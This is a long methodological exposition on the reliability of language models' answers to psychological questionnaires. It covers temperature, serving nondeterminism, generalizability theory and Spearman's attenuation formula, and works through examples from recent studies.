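Charles Spearman and William Brown published the formula separately in 1910 to predict how a test's reliability changes when the test gets longer. The formula for alpha given earlier, kv/(kv + s), is the same formula with items in place of runs. *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not* (2024) applies the Spearman-Brown formula to items, by comparing a model's answers on two halves of an 80-statement questionnaire. Readers therefore need to check whether a "Spearman-Brown" coefficient refers to items or to runs.

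Contreras had 25 models answer each item 30 times, in separate conversations at a temperature of 1, all within one week in March 2026. Correlations between the models' scores from runs 1–15 and their scores from runs 16–30 ranged from 0.965 to 0.994 across the five scales. This is a retest across seeds. Contreras calls it equivalent to a retest because the conversations share nothing, but notes that human retests also include the effects of memory and mood.

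Agreement between halves of the items can differ from agreement between runs. For Boldness, a scale about giving original and confident answers, agreement was 0.927 between item halves and 0.992 between runs. For Deference, a scale about staying within the request and withholding judgment, it was 0.995 between item halves and 0.965 between runs. More runs would hardly make the Boldness scale more reliable, because its remaining error comes mostly from the choice of items.

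The correlations are also high partly because they compare averages of 15 runs. By the formula, the correlation of 0.965 for Deference implies a reliability of about 0.65 for a single run. The correlation of 0.991 for Responsiveness, a scale about adapting to the user, implies 0.88. Combining these reliabilities with the spread of the models' scores gives a typical error of about 0.24 points per run for both scales, so the models answer them about equally consistently. Deference has the lower coefficient because the models differ less on it, with a standard deviation of 0.32 points compared with 0.66 for Responsiveness.

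Contreras also checked directly that averaging leads to the right value. Answer probabilities were available for seven of the models, so Contreras could calculate their expected answers exactly. These correlated at 0.999 with the averages of 30 runs.

### Perfect agreement at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero there is no sampling noise, so two runs should agree perfectly whatever the question is. A model asked to rate its agreement with "Tuesday is heavier than green" from 1 to 5 will return the same number both times. Perfect agreement shows that the computation is repeatable, but it isn't evidence that the item means anything to the model.

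The retest correlation across several models would also be 1, unless all their scores were the same, in which case it would be undefined. For example, Meyer and colleagues ran their 56 models at temperature zero, and a second run would presumably have put the models in the same order. But most of the differences between those models came from a preference for one end of the scale.

Constant answers are also common at higher temperatures. Without personas, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave Sühr and colleagues constant answers to most items at a temperature of 1. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 complete a 60-item questionnaire 100 times at a temperature of 1. It gave the same answer every time to 18 of the items, which they had to leave out of their analysis. Serapio-García and colleagues also removed two items that one model had answered identically under all 1,250 prompts,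 because they could not compute reliability with those items included.

Constant items have to be removed for mathematical reasons, so the coefficient describes a shorter questionnaire that leaves out the model's steadiest answers. Researchers can supply the missing information by reporting how many items were constant and what the answers were.

### Why answers can still vary at temperature zero

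Models that companies run on their own servers sometimes give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. On a calculator that keeps only four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 plus 0.8 rounds to 1,001.

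A language model performs a huge number of such additions for each token. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that servers process requests from many users together in batches, and that the programs on the graphics chips split up their sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The additions for the same prompt can therefore happen in a different order when the server is busy. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that this varying load is the main reason for the differences. *DiFR* (2025) describes another cause in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their components. Other users' requests in the same batch can affect which components process a token.

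These differences are tiny, but they can change the chosen token when the two highest scores are nearly equal, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). If a model answers each questionnaire item with a single number, most items should therefore be unaffected. A model that reasons first is more likely to be affected, because it chooses hundreds or thousands of tokens before it answers, and one changed token can change the rest of the reasoning.

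A fixed seed does not help because there is no random draw for it to control. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, say that users of a hosted service usually cannot remove this variation, but that people who run a model themselves may be able to control it. Engineers have written programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that some serving software has begun to adopt them. These programs guarantee identical results only if the hardware and the rest of the software stay the same.

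Answers at temperature zero can be unstable for items where two options are almost equally likely. Suppose a model is almost evenly split between 3 and 4. At temperature zero, a rounding difference can move its answer by a whole point. At a temperature of 1, the model answers 3 about half the time and 4 the other half, and the same rounding difference has a negligible effect on its average. An average of 100 runs at that temperature has a standard error of 0.05, so for such an item it is more repeatable than a single answer at temperature zero.

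### Temperature changes the true score

Before a model computes probabilities, it assigns each possible token a raw score, or logit. The temperature τ divides the logits z before the model turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose a model's logits for the answers 1 to 5 are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Its most likely answer is 5, but the other answers also have some probability.

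| Temperature | Probability of answering 5 | Average answer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 4.75 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 4.11 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 3.55 | 1.44 |

The true score for that item is the average answer, the mean of the propensity distribution. Here it falls by almost a point and a half as the temperature rises from near 0 to 2. More runs at a temperature of 2 would only make the estimate of 3.55 more precise.

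At very high temperatures all five answers become equally likely, so the average approaches the midpoint, 3. At very low temperatures, it approaches the most likely answer. How much the average moves between these extremes depends on how uncertain the model is. In the earlier example with the answers 3, 4 and 5, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 moved the average only from 4.2 to 4.17, because the probabilities were spread fairly evenly around 4. Temperature would make even less difference where GPT-4 gave the same answer 100 times. Published results vary accordingly. The review *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition* (2024) cites three studies in which personality scores shifted with temperature.

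Temperature can also reverse the order of two models. Suppose a second model, at a temperature of 1, answers 4 three quarters of the time and 5 the rest. Its average is 4.25, slightly above the first model's 4.11. Near temperature zero, it always answers 4 and the first model always answers 5. A low correlation between scores at the two temperatures would then reflect a difference between true scores, which averaging could not remove.

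If the temperature varies between the rows of a dataset, as it did for Peereboom and colleagues, that variation can also produce a positive alpha. Suppose the model in the table answers six items separately, with the same logits for each, and half of the runs use a temperature of 0.5 and the other half 1. Each item then averages 4.75 in the runs at 0.5 and 4.11 in the runs at 1, so the items covary and alpha is 0.37, even though there is only one model and one prompt.

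The case for generalizing over temperature depends on how people will use the model. If a company offers a chatbot at one fixed temperature, scores at other temperatures describe a system its customers never use, so it makes sense to treat each temperature as a different respondent. Developers who build on a model, however, often choose the temperature, and a researcher advising them may want a score that holds over the range they use, perhaps 0 to 1. The true score is then an average over that range, and differences between temperatures count as error, like differences between wordings. Including a temperature of 2 would be harder to justify, because it pulls answers toward the midpoint regardless of the question.

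Using the same temperature for every model does not make their answers equally random. If one model's logits are twice as far apart as another's, it has the same answer probabilities at a temperature of 1 as the other has at 0.5. Comparing the two at the same temperature is still reasonable if that is how people use them.

### The same model on a later day

Suppose a researcher gives a model the Care subscale today and again in six months, with the same prompt, temperature and weights. A person might think differently about suffering by then, after having a child or losing a job. The model hasn't changed, so the second session is equivalent to running it again today with a different seed.

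Human ideas about stability over time therefore don't apply to a fixed model. People change, so retesting them after ten years usually gives a lower correlation than retesting them after two weeks. For a fixed model, the length of the interval should make no difference. Lin accordingly describes retesting a stateless model as a way to characterize how much its responses vary rather than how stable a trait is.

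A later session can therefore check whether anything has changed. Given the standard error of 1.47 points in the earlier example, a 3-point difference between single runs in January and June would be weak evidence of change. With 100 runs on each date, even a one-point shift in the average would be hard to explain by sampling.

The most likely cause of such a shift is a new version of the model. Lin considers unannounced updates the greatest threat to reproducibility and advises researchers to request an exact version through the company's API. Chat websites usually don't allow this, and they may also add a user's custom instructions or stored notes from earlier conversations to the prompt. This changes the prompt, and therefore the true score, even though the weights stay the same. Hydari and Iqbal therefore recommend saving and reusing the model's complete input, since repeating only the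 visible question may not repeat the measurement.

A provider can also change how it runs a model. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* summarizes work by Yuan and colleagues (2025), who found that the number and type of graphics chips and the precision of the arithmetic affected reasoning models' answers and accuracy, even without random sampling. The same model may therefore get somewhat different scores when different companies run it. Contreras collected about 80 percent of DeepSeek R1's answers through its developer and the rest through Microsoft's cloud service, and treated them all as coming from one respondent, which assumes that the differences between the two services are small.

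Stored answers can make retest reliability look too high. If a program saves each response and returns it whenever the same prompt comes up again, two sessions will agree perfectly without the model having answered twice. Lin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic did not do this at the time of writing, but that researchers' own software may. Lin suggests switching the feature off or adding a unique identifier to each prompt. Switching it off is cleaner, because an identifier slightly changes the prompt.

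Few studies have retested hosted models weeks apart. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes a two-week retest of GPT-3.5 by Huang and colleagues that spanned two versions of the model. The average Big Five scores did not differ significantly. This suggests that the update changed the model's answers little, although there may have been too few runs to detect a small shift. The retest also cannot yield a reliability coefficient because it covered only one model.

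Zierahn and colleagues call the evidence on stability over time limited and inconclusive. Some studies they cite found similar scores on different occasions, but Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024) found limited stability. The studies that found similar scores do not settle the question because they lack retest coefficients. A more informative study would test several models many times on each of two dates and report the correlation between seeds alongside the correlation between dates.

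If updates change the scores, it is debatable whether the new version is still the same respondent. Someone who opens a chatbot under its product name gets whichever version is current. For that user, successive versions resemble stages in a person's life, and it makes sense again to ask whether scores are stable over time. For a researcher who has published results about one dated version, the next version is a new model that needs its own test.

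### Question order, reasoning and conversation history

Conversation history can change a model's answers within a single session. The largest study of this kind, *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026), used a testing framework called PERSIST to collect more than two million responses from 25 open models. The models answered 71 questions from the Big Five Inventory and a 27-item questionnaire on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy.

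The paper's main experiments measured instability with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed, and did not repeat the questionnaire on new days. The researchers put the questions in 250 random orders and, in other experiments, used 100 paraphrases of each question. The models saw their earlier questions and answers, so a new order changed the prompt for nearly every question. The researchers note that the order would make no difference without that history.

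Larger models varied less than smaller ones, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 5. If the researchers had used 250 seeds instead of 250 orders, the standard deviations would have been zero apart from rounding. A model can therefore look perfectly stable or noticeably unstable, depending on whether the researcher varies the seed or the order.

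Tosato and colleagues go well beyond their evidence when they conclude that current models may lack the architectural foundations for genuine behavioral consistency. They calculated the variation for single questions, but a trait score averages several. If the deviations were independent, averaging eight questions would reduce a variation of 0.3 points to about 0.11, though deviations within one conversation may well go in the same direction and cancel out less. The study also reports no reliability coefficients, which would show whether the variation is large compared with the differences between models.

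In the reasoning experiment, the researchers again shuffled the questions and raised the temperature to 0.6, because reasoning models perform poorly at zero. Each run had a new question order and new random draws. Answers varied more when models reasoned before answering, and for OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models the variation grew with the amount of reasoning. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model produces different justifications in different runs and so reaches different answers. This is plausible, but reasoning could also make a model more sensitive to question order. Repeating one order with many seeds would distinguish the two explanations. If the variation comes from randomly sampled reasoning, it is sampling noise that averaging removes.

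The researchers found it paradoxical that many of the reasoning models also became more certain of their answers. They measured certainty by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the probability of the answer and is therefore lowest when the model is surest. The law of total variance resolves the paradox:

$$\text{Var}(X) = E\big[\text{Var}(X \mid \text{reasoning})\big] + \text{Var}\big(E[X \mid \text{reasoning}]\big)$$

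Suppose half of the reasoning that a model might write leads it to answer 5 with certainty, and the other half leads it to answer 3 with certainty. Once the reasoning is written, the model has no uncertainty about its answer. But across runs the answers have a standard deviation of 1, all of it from differences in the reasoning. Reading the answer probabilities after one piece of reasoning therefore does not give the model's true score.

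The experiment on conversation history again used a temperature of zero. It compared how much answers varied across paraphrases when models saw each question alone and when they also saw the earlier conversation. History made answers much more variable in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters, and less variable in the four larger models. This may be because a small model's early answers change with the wording and then affect its later ones, while a large model uses its earlier answers to stay consistent. However, the four larger models come from only two families, Llama and Qwen, so the benefit of history may not extend to other large models.

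## Separating items, wordings and runs in one design

Alpha compares items, paraphrased forms compare wordings, and retests with new seeds compare runs. A researcher who computes all three for the same models gets three different numbers, none of which shows how well the models would keep their order if items, wording and run all changed together. Generalizability theory handles all these conditions in a single analysis. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, date it to a 1963 article by Cronbach and two colleagues. Cronbach (2004) came to doubt that alpha was the best way to judge a test's reliability and described it as a small part of this larger system.

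### Facets and variance components

The researcher first chooses the object of measurement, which is whatever the scores should distinguish. Here it is the models, so lasting differences between models are the signal. A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the item, the wording or the run. (Personality researchers also use the word for a part of a trait.)

A facet is random if the conditions in the study stand for a larger set, from which a new study might draw others. For example, *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* treats its raters as a random sample from an infinite universe of interchangeable raters. If a facet is fixed, the results apply only to the conditions studied.

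Suppose every model answers every item several times under each of several wordings of the instructions. Each answer is then a sum:

$$X = \mu + M + I + W + MI + MW + IW + E$$

The overall average is μ. M is how far a model's answers generally lie above or below that average, and I and W are the same for an item and a wording. MI is a model's particular response to an item, such as an unusually strong objection to killing. MW is its particular response to a wording, as when "Rate your agreement" draws higher answers from this model than from the others. IW covers wordings that raise the answers to some items for all models, and E is the remainder, which here is random sampling. The variance of each term is called a variance component.

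If a model's score is its average over a number of items, wordings and runs per wording, the relative coefficient is

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{m}}{\sigma^2_{m} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mw}}{n_w} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{e}}{n_i n_w n_r}}$$

It is called relative because it concerns comparisons between models. A wording that raises every model's answers by half a point does not change these comparisons, so the formula leaves out W, I and IW.

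Differences between items, wordings or runs that shift all models' scores alike matter if, for example, a company accepts only models with a Care score above 24. The absolute coefficient therefore adds the variances of these shifts to the error, each divided by the number of conditions averaged. When a paraphrased Political Compass moved four of five models to the right, most of that movement was probably a shared shift. Such a shift would hardly affect a ranking, but it would affect any statement about where a model stands.

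### Four ways to spend the calls

Take the Care items again, with the following invented components for a single answer: 0.05 for models, 0.10 for model by item, 0.05 for model by wording, and 0.50 for the residual. With six items, one wording and one run,

$$G = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + \frac{0.10}{6} + 0.05 + \frac{0.50}{6}} = \frac{0.05}{0.20} = 0.25$$

The same components give the coefficient for designs that nobody has run yet:

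| Items | Wordings | Runs per wording | Answers per model | Relative coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 1 | 30 | 180 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 10 | 3 | 180 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 10 | 3 | 900 | 0.85 |

Thirty runs of one wording remove nearly all the sampling noise, but the models' reactions to that wording remain, and their variance is as large as the signal. More runs could never raise the coefficient above 0.43. Spreading the same 180 calls over ten wordings costs nothing extra and raises it to 0.67. After that, the models' reactions to the six items are the largest source of error, and even an unlimited number of wordings would leave the coefficient at 0.75. Going further requires new items. (All 30 would have to be about care, so the 30 items of the full Moral Foundations Questionnaire would not do.)

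The absolute coefficient can be much lower. For the design with six items and ten wordings, it is only 0.28 if the item variance is 0.60, the wording variance is 0.05 and IW is zero. Six items are enough to compare these models fairly well, but not to say how high they would score on care items in general.

The example leaves out higher-order interactions, such as a model's reaction to one particular item in one particular wording. Paraphrasing the items themselves, rather than the instructions, would produce many such reactions. Extra runs would not reduce the variance they cause. If that variance made up 0.10 of the residual of 0.50, 30 runs of one wording would give a coefficient of 0.37 instead of 0.42. The coefficient for the design with ten wordings would hardly change, at 0.66.

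Estimating this interaction separately takes at least two runs of each item in each wording. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how prompt changes affect models' answers to test questions, used only one run for each combination. Its prompt component therefore includes any variation between runs, and the paper calls it an upper bound.

### What each coefficient counts as error

The coefficients from earlier sections use the same components and differ in which ones they count as signal. For six items, one wording and one run, the variance of the models' scores is 0.20, and the results are:

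| Coefficient | Signal | Error | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest with a new seed | model, model by item, model by wording | residual | 0.58 |
| Alpha | model, model by wording | model by item, residual | 0.50 |
| Agreement between two wordings | model, model by item | model by wording, residual | 0.33 |
| Relative coefficient | model | model by item, model by wording, residual | 0.25 |

All four coefficients describe the same scores, but the gaps between them grow when a researcher averages over many runs. With 30 runs of one wording, the retest correlation is 0.98 and alpha is 0.84, but the relative coefficient is 0.42. A paper could report the two high values correctly even though its ranking of the models could change considerably with new instructions and new items.

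Human testing has the same problem on a smaller scale. *A novel way to quantify schizophrenia symptoms in clinical trials* cites a study in which conventional coefficients were up to 24 percent too high because each leaves out some sources of error.

*A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities* describes two interpretations of alpha. Classical test theory assumes that any repetition would use the same items, so the models' reactions to the six items are part of the signal, and the alpha of 0.50 is a lower bound for the reliability of 0.58. Generalizability theory treats the items as a sample from a larger pool, so 0.50 is the correct value for six new items. Both interpretations assume that the wording stays the same.

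### A condition that never changes

If a study uses only one wording, the variance in models' general levels can't be separated from the variance in their reactions to that wording. The data give only the sum, 0.10, and no formula can recover the two components of 0.05 each. The same is true of any other condition the study holds fixed.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows this for a model that grades texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 210 short answers to science questions against checklists of ten statements. Zhu had constructed the answers, so knew the correct verdicts. For the 180 answers with usable output, 4.72 percent of the model's verdicts were wrong, nearly always because it accepted a statement that the answer did not contain. Internal consistency, measured with the version of alpha for yes-or-no data, was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts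 and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A judge that made no errors would therefore have received almost the same reliability estimate.

The near tie is partly a coincidence. The judge's mistakes clustered in certain answers, which raised the coefficient. The same rate of mistakes scattered at random would have lowered it to about 0.47. Zhu also simulated judges with a constant error rate of 4.72 percent, and the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the number of statements varied between answers. The coefficient depended mostly on the answers, because the judge and its instructions were the same in every row.

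The lesson applies only partly to questionnaires. If the rows are different models, alpha does reflect differences between them, but it cannot measure the effects of the instructions, the answer format or anything else that all the models share. If one model answers as many personas, the parallel with Zhu's study is much closer, because the personas take the place of the graded answers and alpha again depends on how varied they are. In neither case can researchers make Zhu's comparison with error-free verdicts, because nobody knows the correct rating for an item such as how relevant cruelty is to a language model's idea of right and wrong.

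Using several judges in one design makes it possible to measure how much the scores depend on the judge. Baihan Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, had 11 open models rate depression symptoms from 189 interviews, using five wordings of the request and several response formats. The choice of model accounted for 30.0 percent of the variance in the scores, and stable differences between the people interviewed accounted for 10.5 percent. The study measures people, so differences between models count as error, although they would be signal in a study where the models answer a questionnaire. The absolute coefficient was 0.11 for one model with one wording and format, and averaging over all the models, wordings and formats raised it to 0.53.

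In this study, Baihan Lin also compared reliability with accuracy across 880 combinations of model, wording and other choices. The median alpha was 0.91, but alpha had a correlation of just 0.02 with how well the ratings picked out people who had reported depression on a standard questionnaire. Agreement between wordings had a correlation of 0.71 with that accuracy. A model can form one general impression of a person and apply it to all eight symptoms, which makes the ratings consistent even if the impression is wrong. Alpha was more informative among combinations that used the same model, where its median correlation with accuracy was 0.51.

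### Components from a study of model preferences

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, estimated the components with models as respondents. Eight models gave their preferences about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, repetitive work and human oversight. Hung used five question formats and repeated each five times. In one format, the model chose between two outcomes. In another, it answered how much of one outcome it would trade for another. The main analysis required complete data, so it covers only five models. The other three, including Claude, gave too many unusable answers.

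The object of measurement was each model's profile, meaning how it rated the outcomes relative to one another. The component for profiles that held across formats was 0.028. The component for profiles that changed with the format was 0.196, and the residual was 0.328. The coefficient for five formats and five runs is therefore

$$\frac{0.028}{0.028 + \frac{0.196}{5} + \frac{0.328}{25}} = 0.35$$

The coefficient is 0.05 for a single format and a single run. Doubling the runs would raise the 0.35 only to 0.38, but doubling the formats would raise it to 0.52. As in the Care example, varying the questions raises the coefficient more than repeating them. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

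The figure of 38 is only a rough guide, because it assumes that new formats would differ from one another as much as the five in the study, which are an odd mixture. Averaged over the models, the profile from choosing between outcomes correlated 0.99 with the profile from predicting that choice, so these are almost the same format. The profile from choosing correlated −0.29 with the profile from a format that described costs and benefits in words. Thirty-eight variants of the choice question would probably agree very well, but their agreement would not be evidence that the preferences extend to anything else. The five formats also differ far more than two wordings of a Care item do, so the model-by-wording component is probably smaller in an ordinary questionnaire.

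Variance components also depend on what the researcher scores. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36 percent of the variance in response originality to the prompt, 41 percent to the choice of model and 11 percent to variation within a model. For fluency, the shares were 4, 51 and 34 percent. Researchers planning a study of moral questionnaires therefore need to estimate the components in a small pilot study rather than borrow them from another task. A large share for prompts does not necessarily make the ranking of models unstable, because a prompt that shifts all models' scores equally leaves the ranking unchanged.

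### The universe of wordings

The formula treats the ten wordings as a random sample of all acceptable ways to ask about cruelty, but nobody has a list of those to sample from. Researchers write a few variants or ask a model to write them, so the variance component for wording depends on what they consider acceptable.

A single prompt can change how much of the variance is attributed to prompts. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) gave models a multiple-choice knowledge test with several versions of the instructions. Across four versions, accuracy ranged from 83.9 to 85.3 percent, and prompts accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance of the estimated average score. A fifth version did not tell the models to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Including this version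 and scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70 percent. Messing excluded it under a rule that all variants must have the same task, content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. That seems sensible, since a cut-off response is little evidence of what a model knows, but a looser rule would have led to the opposite conclusion about prompts.

In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave the Big Five Inventory to 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, each playing five personas. They used five versions each of the persona description, the instructions, the items and the symbols for the answer options, such as 1 to 5 or A to E. In most models, changing the instructions or the symbols affected the answers more than paraphrasing the persona or the item did. A study that only paraphrases items would therefore tend to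 find a smaller wording component than one that also changes the symbols. Schwager and colleagues limited their variations to prompts that "researchers might realistically design", and they acknowledge that nobody can fully verify that such prompts are equivalent.

Some variants come close to changing the question. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models ten questions from international values surveys, under 30 system prompts with different tones and descriptions of the respondent. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, the variation across seeds and prompts exceeded the spread between models. But one prompt describes the respondent as a world citizen, and one question is about national pride. A world citizen might reasonably answer that question differently, so counting the difference as error could overstate the noise. Nguyen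 and Ahmad also add the standard deviations for seeds and prompts, and describe the sum as a conservative upper bound.

A researcher can avoid defining a universe of wordings by treating the wordings as fixed and publishing the list. The score is then a model's average over those wordings, and their effects on its answers count as signal. In the Care example, this raises the coefficient from 0.67 to 0.74 for ten wordings with three runs each, and from 0.42 to 0.84 for one wording with 30 runs. Whether the wordings are treated as a random sample therefore matters a great deal for studies with a single wording and fairly little for studies with ten. The list still has to be varied, because ten paraphrases by the same author may share a slant that averaging cannot remove.

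### The population of models

The models are not a random sample either. Messing treats them as fixed because evaluators usually pick particular models and don't want to generalize to a population. That suits a company choosing among five chatbots, but a claim that a questionnaire is reliable "for language models" requires a population, and its boundaries change with every release.

Models also resemble one another. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of school lessons, and the models' ratings correlated more with each other than with those of human experts. If models' answers to a questionnaire are similarly alike, the model component will be small, and it will not include any tendency that all the models share.

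Models from the same family may resemble each other most. Suppose that 0.04 of the model component of 0.05 comes from differences between families and 0.01 from differences within them. If the other components stayed the same, the design with six items, ten wordings and three runs would have a coefficient of 0.67 for a mixed panel but only 0.29 for models from a single family. A panel with many models from one family also contains fewer independent differences than its size suggests.

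Shared ancestry is not a dependable guide to resemblance, though. In Hung's data, two models built on the same Llama weights had profiles with a correlation of 0.05, while GLM and Kimi, from different companies, reached 0.95. (One of the Llama-based models gave usable answers to only 37 percent of the calls, so noise may explain much of the low value.)

Small panels make the estimated components imprecise even if every model is independent. In the design with a coefficient of 0.67, even if the researcher knew all the error components exactly and the scores were normally distributed, the 95 percent interval for the coefficient would run from 0.31 to 0.90 with ten models and from 0.53 to 0.79 with 50. Hung's coefficients for single outcomes, which range from 0 for deleting a model's weights to 0.89 for human oversight, depend on differences among only five models. Four of these coefficients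 are zero because the estimated model component was negative, which is impossible for a variance, and Hung replaced it with zero. A negative estimate can easily happen by chance when the true component is small but positive.

Using too few wordings causes the same difficulty. Zhu simulated a judge whose verdicts depended on the phrasing of its instructions but never varied between runs. A retest would have given a coefficient of 1.00. Using three phrasings revealed the problem on average, with a mean absolute coefficient of 0.865, but 90 percent of the simulated studies fell between 0.667 and 0.988.

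## How unreliability limits the correlation with behavior

People who give a questionnaire to a language model usually want to predict what the model will do. Suppose a researcher gives the Care subscale to a group of models and also measures how often each model comforts a distressed user before answering their question. The correlation between the two measures across the models is the questionnaire's criterion validity, and the behavior is the criterion. Random error in either measure lowers this correlation, which psychologists call attenuation. Charles Spearman worked out the size of this effect in 1904.

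### Spearman's formula

The questionnaire score is a true score plus an error, X = T + E, and so is the measure of behavior, Y = U + F. Here U is the average behavior a model would show over endless repetitions of the same task. The covariance of the two observed scores has four parts:

$$\text{Cov}(X,Y) = \text{Cov}(T,U) + \text{Cov}(T,F) + \text{Cov}(E,U) + \text{Cov}(E,F)$$

If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, the last three parts are zero. Error therefore adds nothing to the covariance, but it does add to the variance of each score. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so it shrinks:

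$$r_{XY} = \frac{\text{Cov}(T,U)}{\text{SD}(X)\,\text{SD}(Y)} = r_{TU} \times \frac{\text{SD}(T)}{\text{SD}(X)} \times \frac{\text{SD}(U)}{\text{SD}(Y)}$$

Reliability is Var(T)/Var(X), so each of the two ratios is the square root of a reliability. Writing the reliabilities as ρ gives Spearman's formula:

$$r_{XY} = r_{TU}\,\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

The two vocabulary tests that Ana and Ben took provide a simple check of the formula. Both tests had a reliability of 0.8, and each person's true score was the same on both, so the formula gives 1 × √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.8, which matches the correlation between the two tests.

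The correlation between true scores cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the criterion contains no error, the limit is the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. Revelle and Condon explain that this square root is the correlation between a test and its own true score, and a test cannot correlate more highly with anything else.

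*From Prompts to Constructs* gives the example of a personality questionnaire with a retest reliability of 0.40. Even with a perfect criterion, the highest expected correlation is √0.40, or 0.63. If the true scores correlated at 0.5, the observed correlation would be about 0.32.

Because the observed correlation varies with the square root of reliability, it rises little when an already reliable test is improved. *A standard for test reliability in group research* puts the point of diminishing returns at a reliability of about 0.80, and going from there to a perfectly reliable test would raise an observed correlation by only 12 percent.

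The formula applies to language models only if the reliability is that of the score used in the correlation, it is computed from the same rows of data as the correlation, and the errors in the questionnaire and the behavior are unrelated.

### Matching the reliability to the score

If the 0.40 is the reliability of a single run across models, averaging ten runs raises the reliability to 0.87 by the Spearman-Brown formula, and the limit rises from 0.63 to 0.93. The researcher also needs to average repeated observations of the behavior. The last column shows the limit when the behavior also has a reliability of 0.40, for instance because the researcher observed each model only once.

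| Questionnaire runs averaged | Reliability | Limit with a perfect criterion | Limit with a criterion of reliability 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.985 | 0.99 | 0.63 |

When the behavioral measure is noisy, running the questionnaire 100 times raises the maximum possible correlation less than running both measures ten times each, which would raise it to 0.87. Researchers can therefore overcome the limit that sampling noise sets for language models, provided they repeat the behavioral task too.

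Averaging runs does not remove the other sources of error, and whether these lower the limit depends on the behavior. In the last section's example, a single run of six Care items in one wording had a retest reliability of 0.58 (square root 0.76), an alpha of 0.50 (0.71) and a relative coefficient of 0.25 (0.50). Only 0.76 is a strict limit on the correlation for every behavior. If a model has a stable tendency specific to questions about killing, that tendency affects every run and might help predict the model's behavior, even though alpha counts it as error. A correlation of 0.73 is therefore possible, although it exceeds the square root of alpha.

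The 0.50 applies if the behavior depends only on a model's general concern with care. In that case, the model's opinions on particular subjects and its reactions to the wording are only noise. With 30 runs, the strict limit rises to 0.99, but the limit for general concern rises only to 0.65.

### Matching the reliability to the rows

Reliability has to be estimated from the respondents that the correlation compares. In the earlier table of Care designs, single runs of different personas had an alpha of 0.857, and single runs of different models had an alpha of 0.375. The square roots are 0.93 and 0.61. If a researcher correlates Care scores with behavior across models, the relevant figure is 0.61, because 0.93 depends on how much the personas differ. The 0.93 would apply to a study that correlates those personas' scores with their behavior.

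Researchers who study people often make a similar mistake. According to Nimon, Zientek and Henson (2012), in *The assumption of a reliable instrument and other pitfalls to avoid*, many quote a coefficient from the test manual or from earlier research and assume it holds for their own data. The alpha of 0.62 among the Norwegian respondents implies a limit of 0.79 only for studies of similar people, so it can't be used to calculate a limit for studies of chatbots.

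The limit also depends on which models are tested. The Care design with ten wordings had a coefficient of 0.67 for a mixed panel and 0.29 for models from a single family, so the limit for general concern drops from 0.82 to 0.54. The behavior also has to differ between the models. If every model comforts every distressed user, the behavior has no variance and its correlation with the questionnaire score is undefined.

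### Errors that the questionnaire and the behavior share

Spearman's formula leaves out Cov(E, F), the covariance between the two errors. Error makes up a share 1 − ρ of each score's variance, so including it gives

$$r_{XY} = r_{TU}\,\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y} + r_{EF}\,\sqrt{(1-\rho_X)(1-\rho_Y)}$$

Suppose both reliabilities are 0.5, the true scores are unrelated and the errors correlate at 0.8. The first term is zero and the second is 0.8 × 0.5, so the observed correlation is 0.40. This is below the limit of 0.5 from Spearman's formula, so nothing looks wrong, but the questionnaire does not predict behavior in a separate conversation.

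A shared conversation can produce errors like these. When the questionnaire and the behavioral task are combined in one conversation, as in Kocielnik and colleagues, the model's answers are still in the context during the task. Chance variation in the answers can then affect the behavior, just as it can affect answers to later items, and this can raise or lower the observed correlation.

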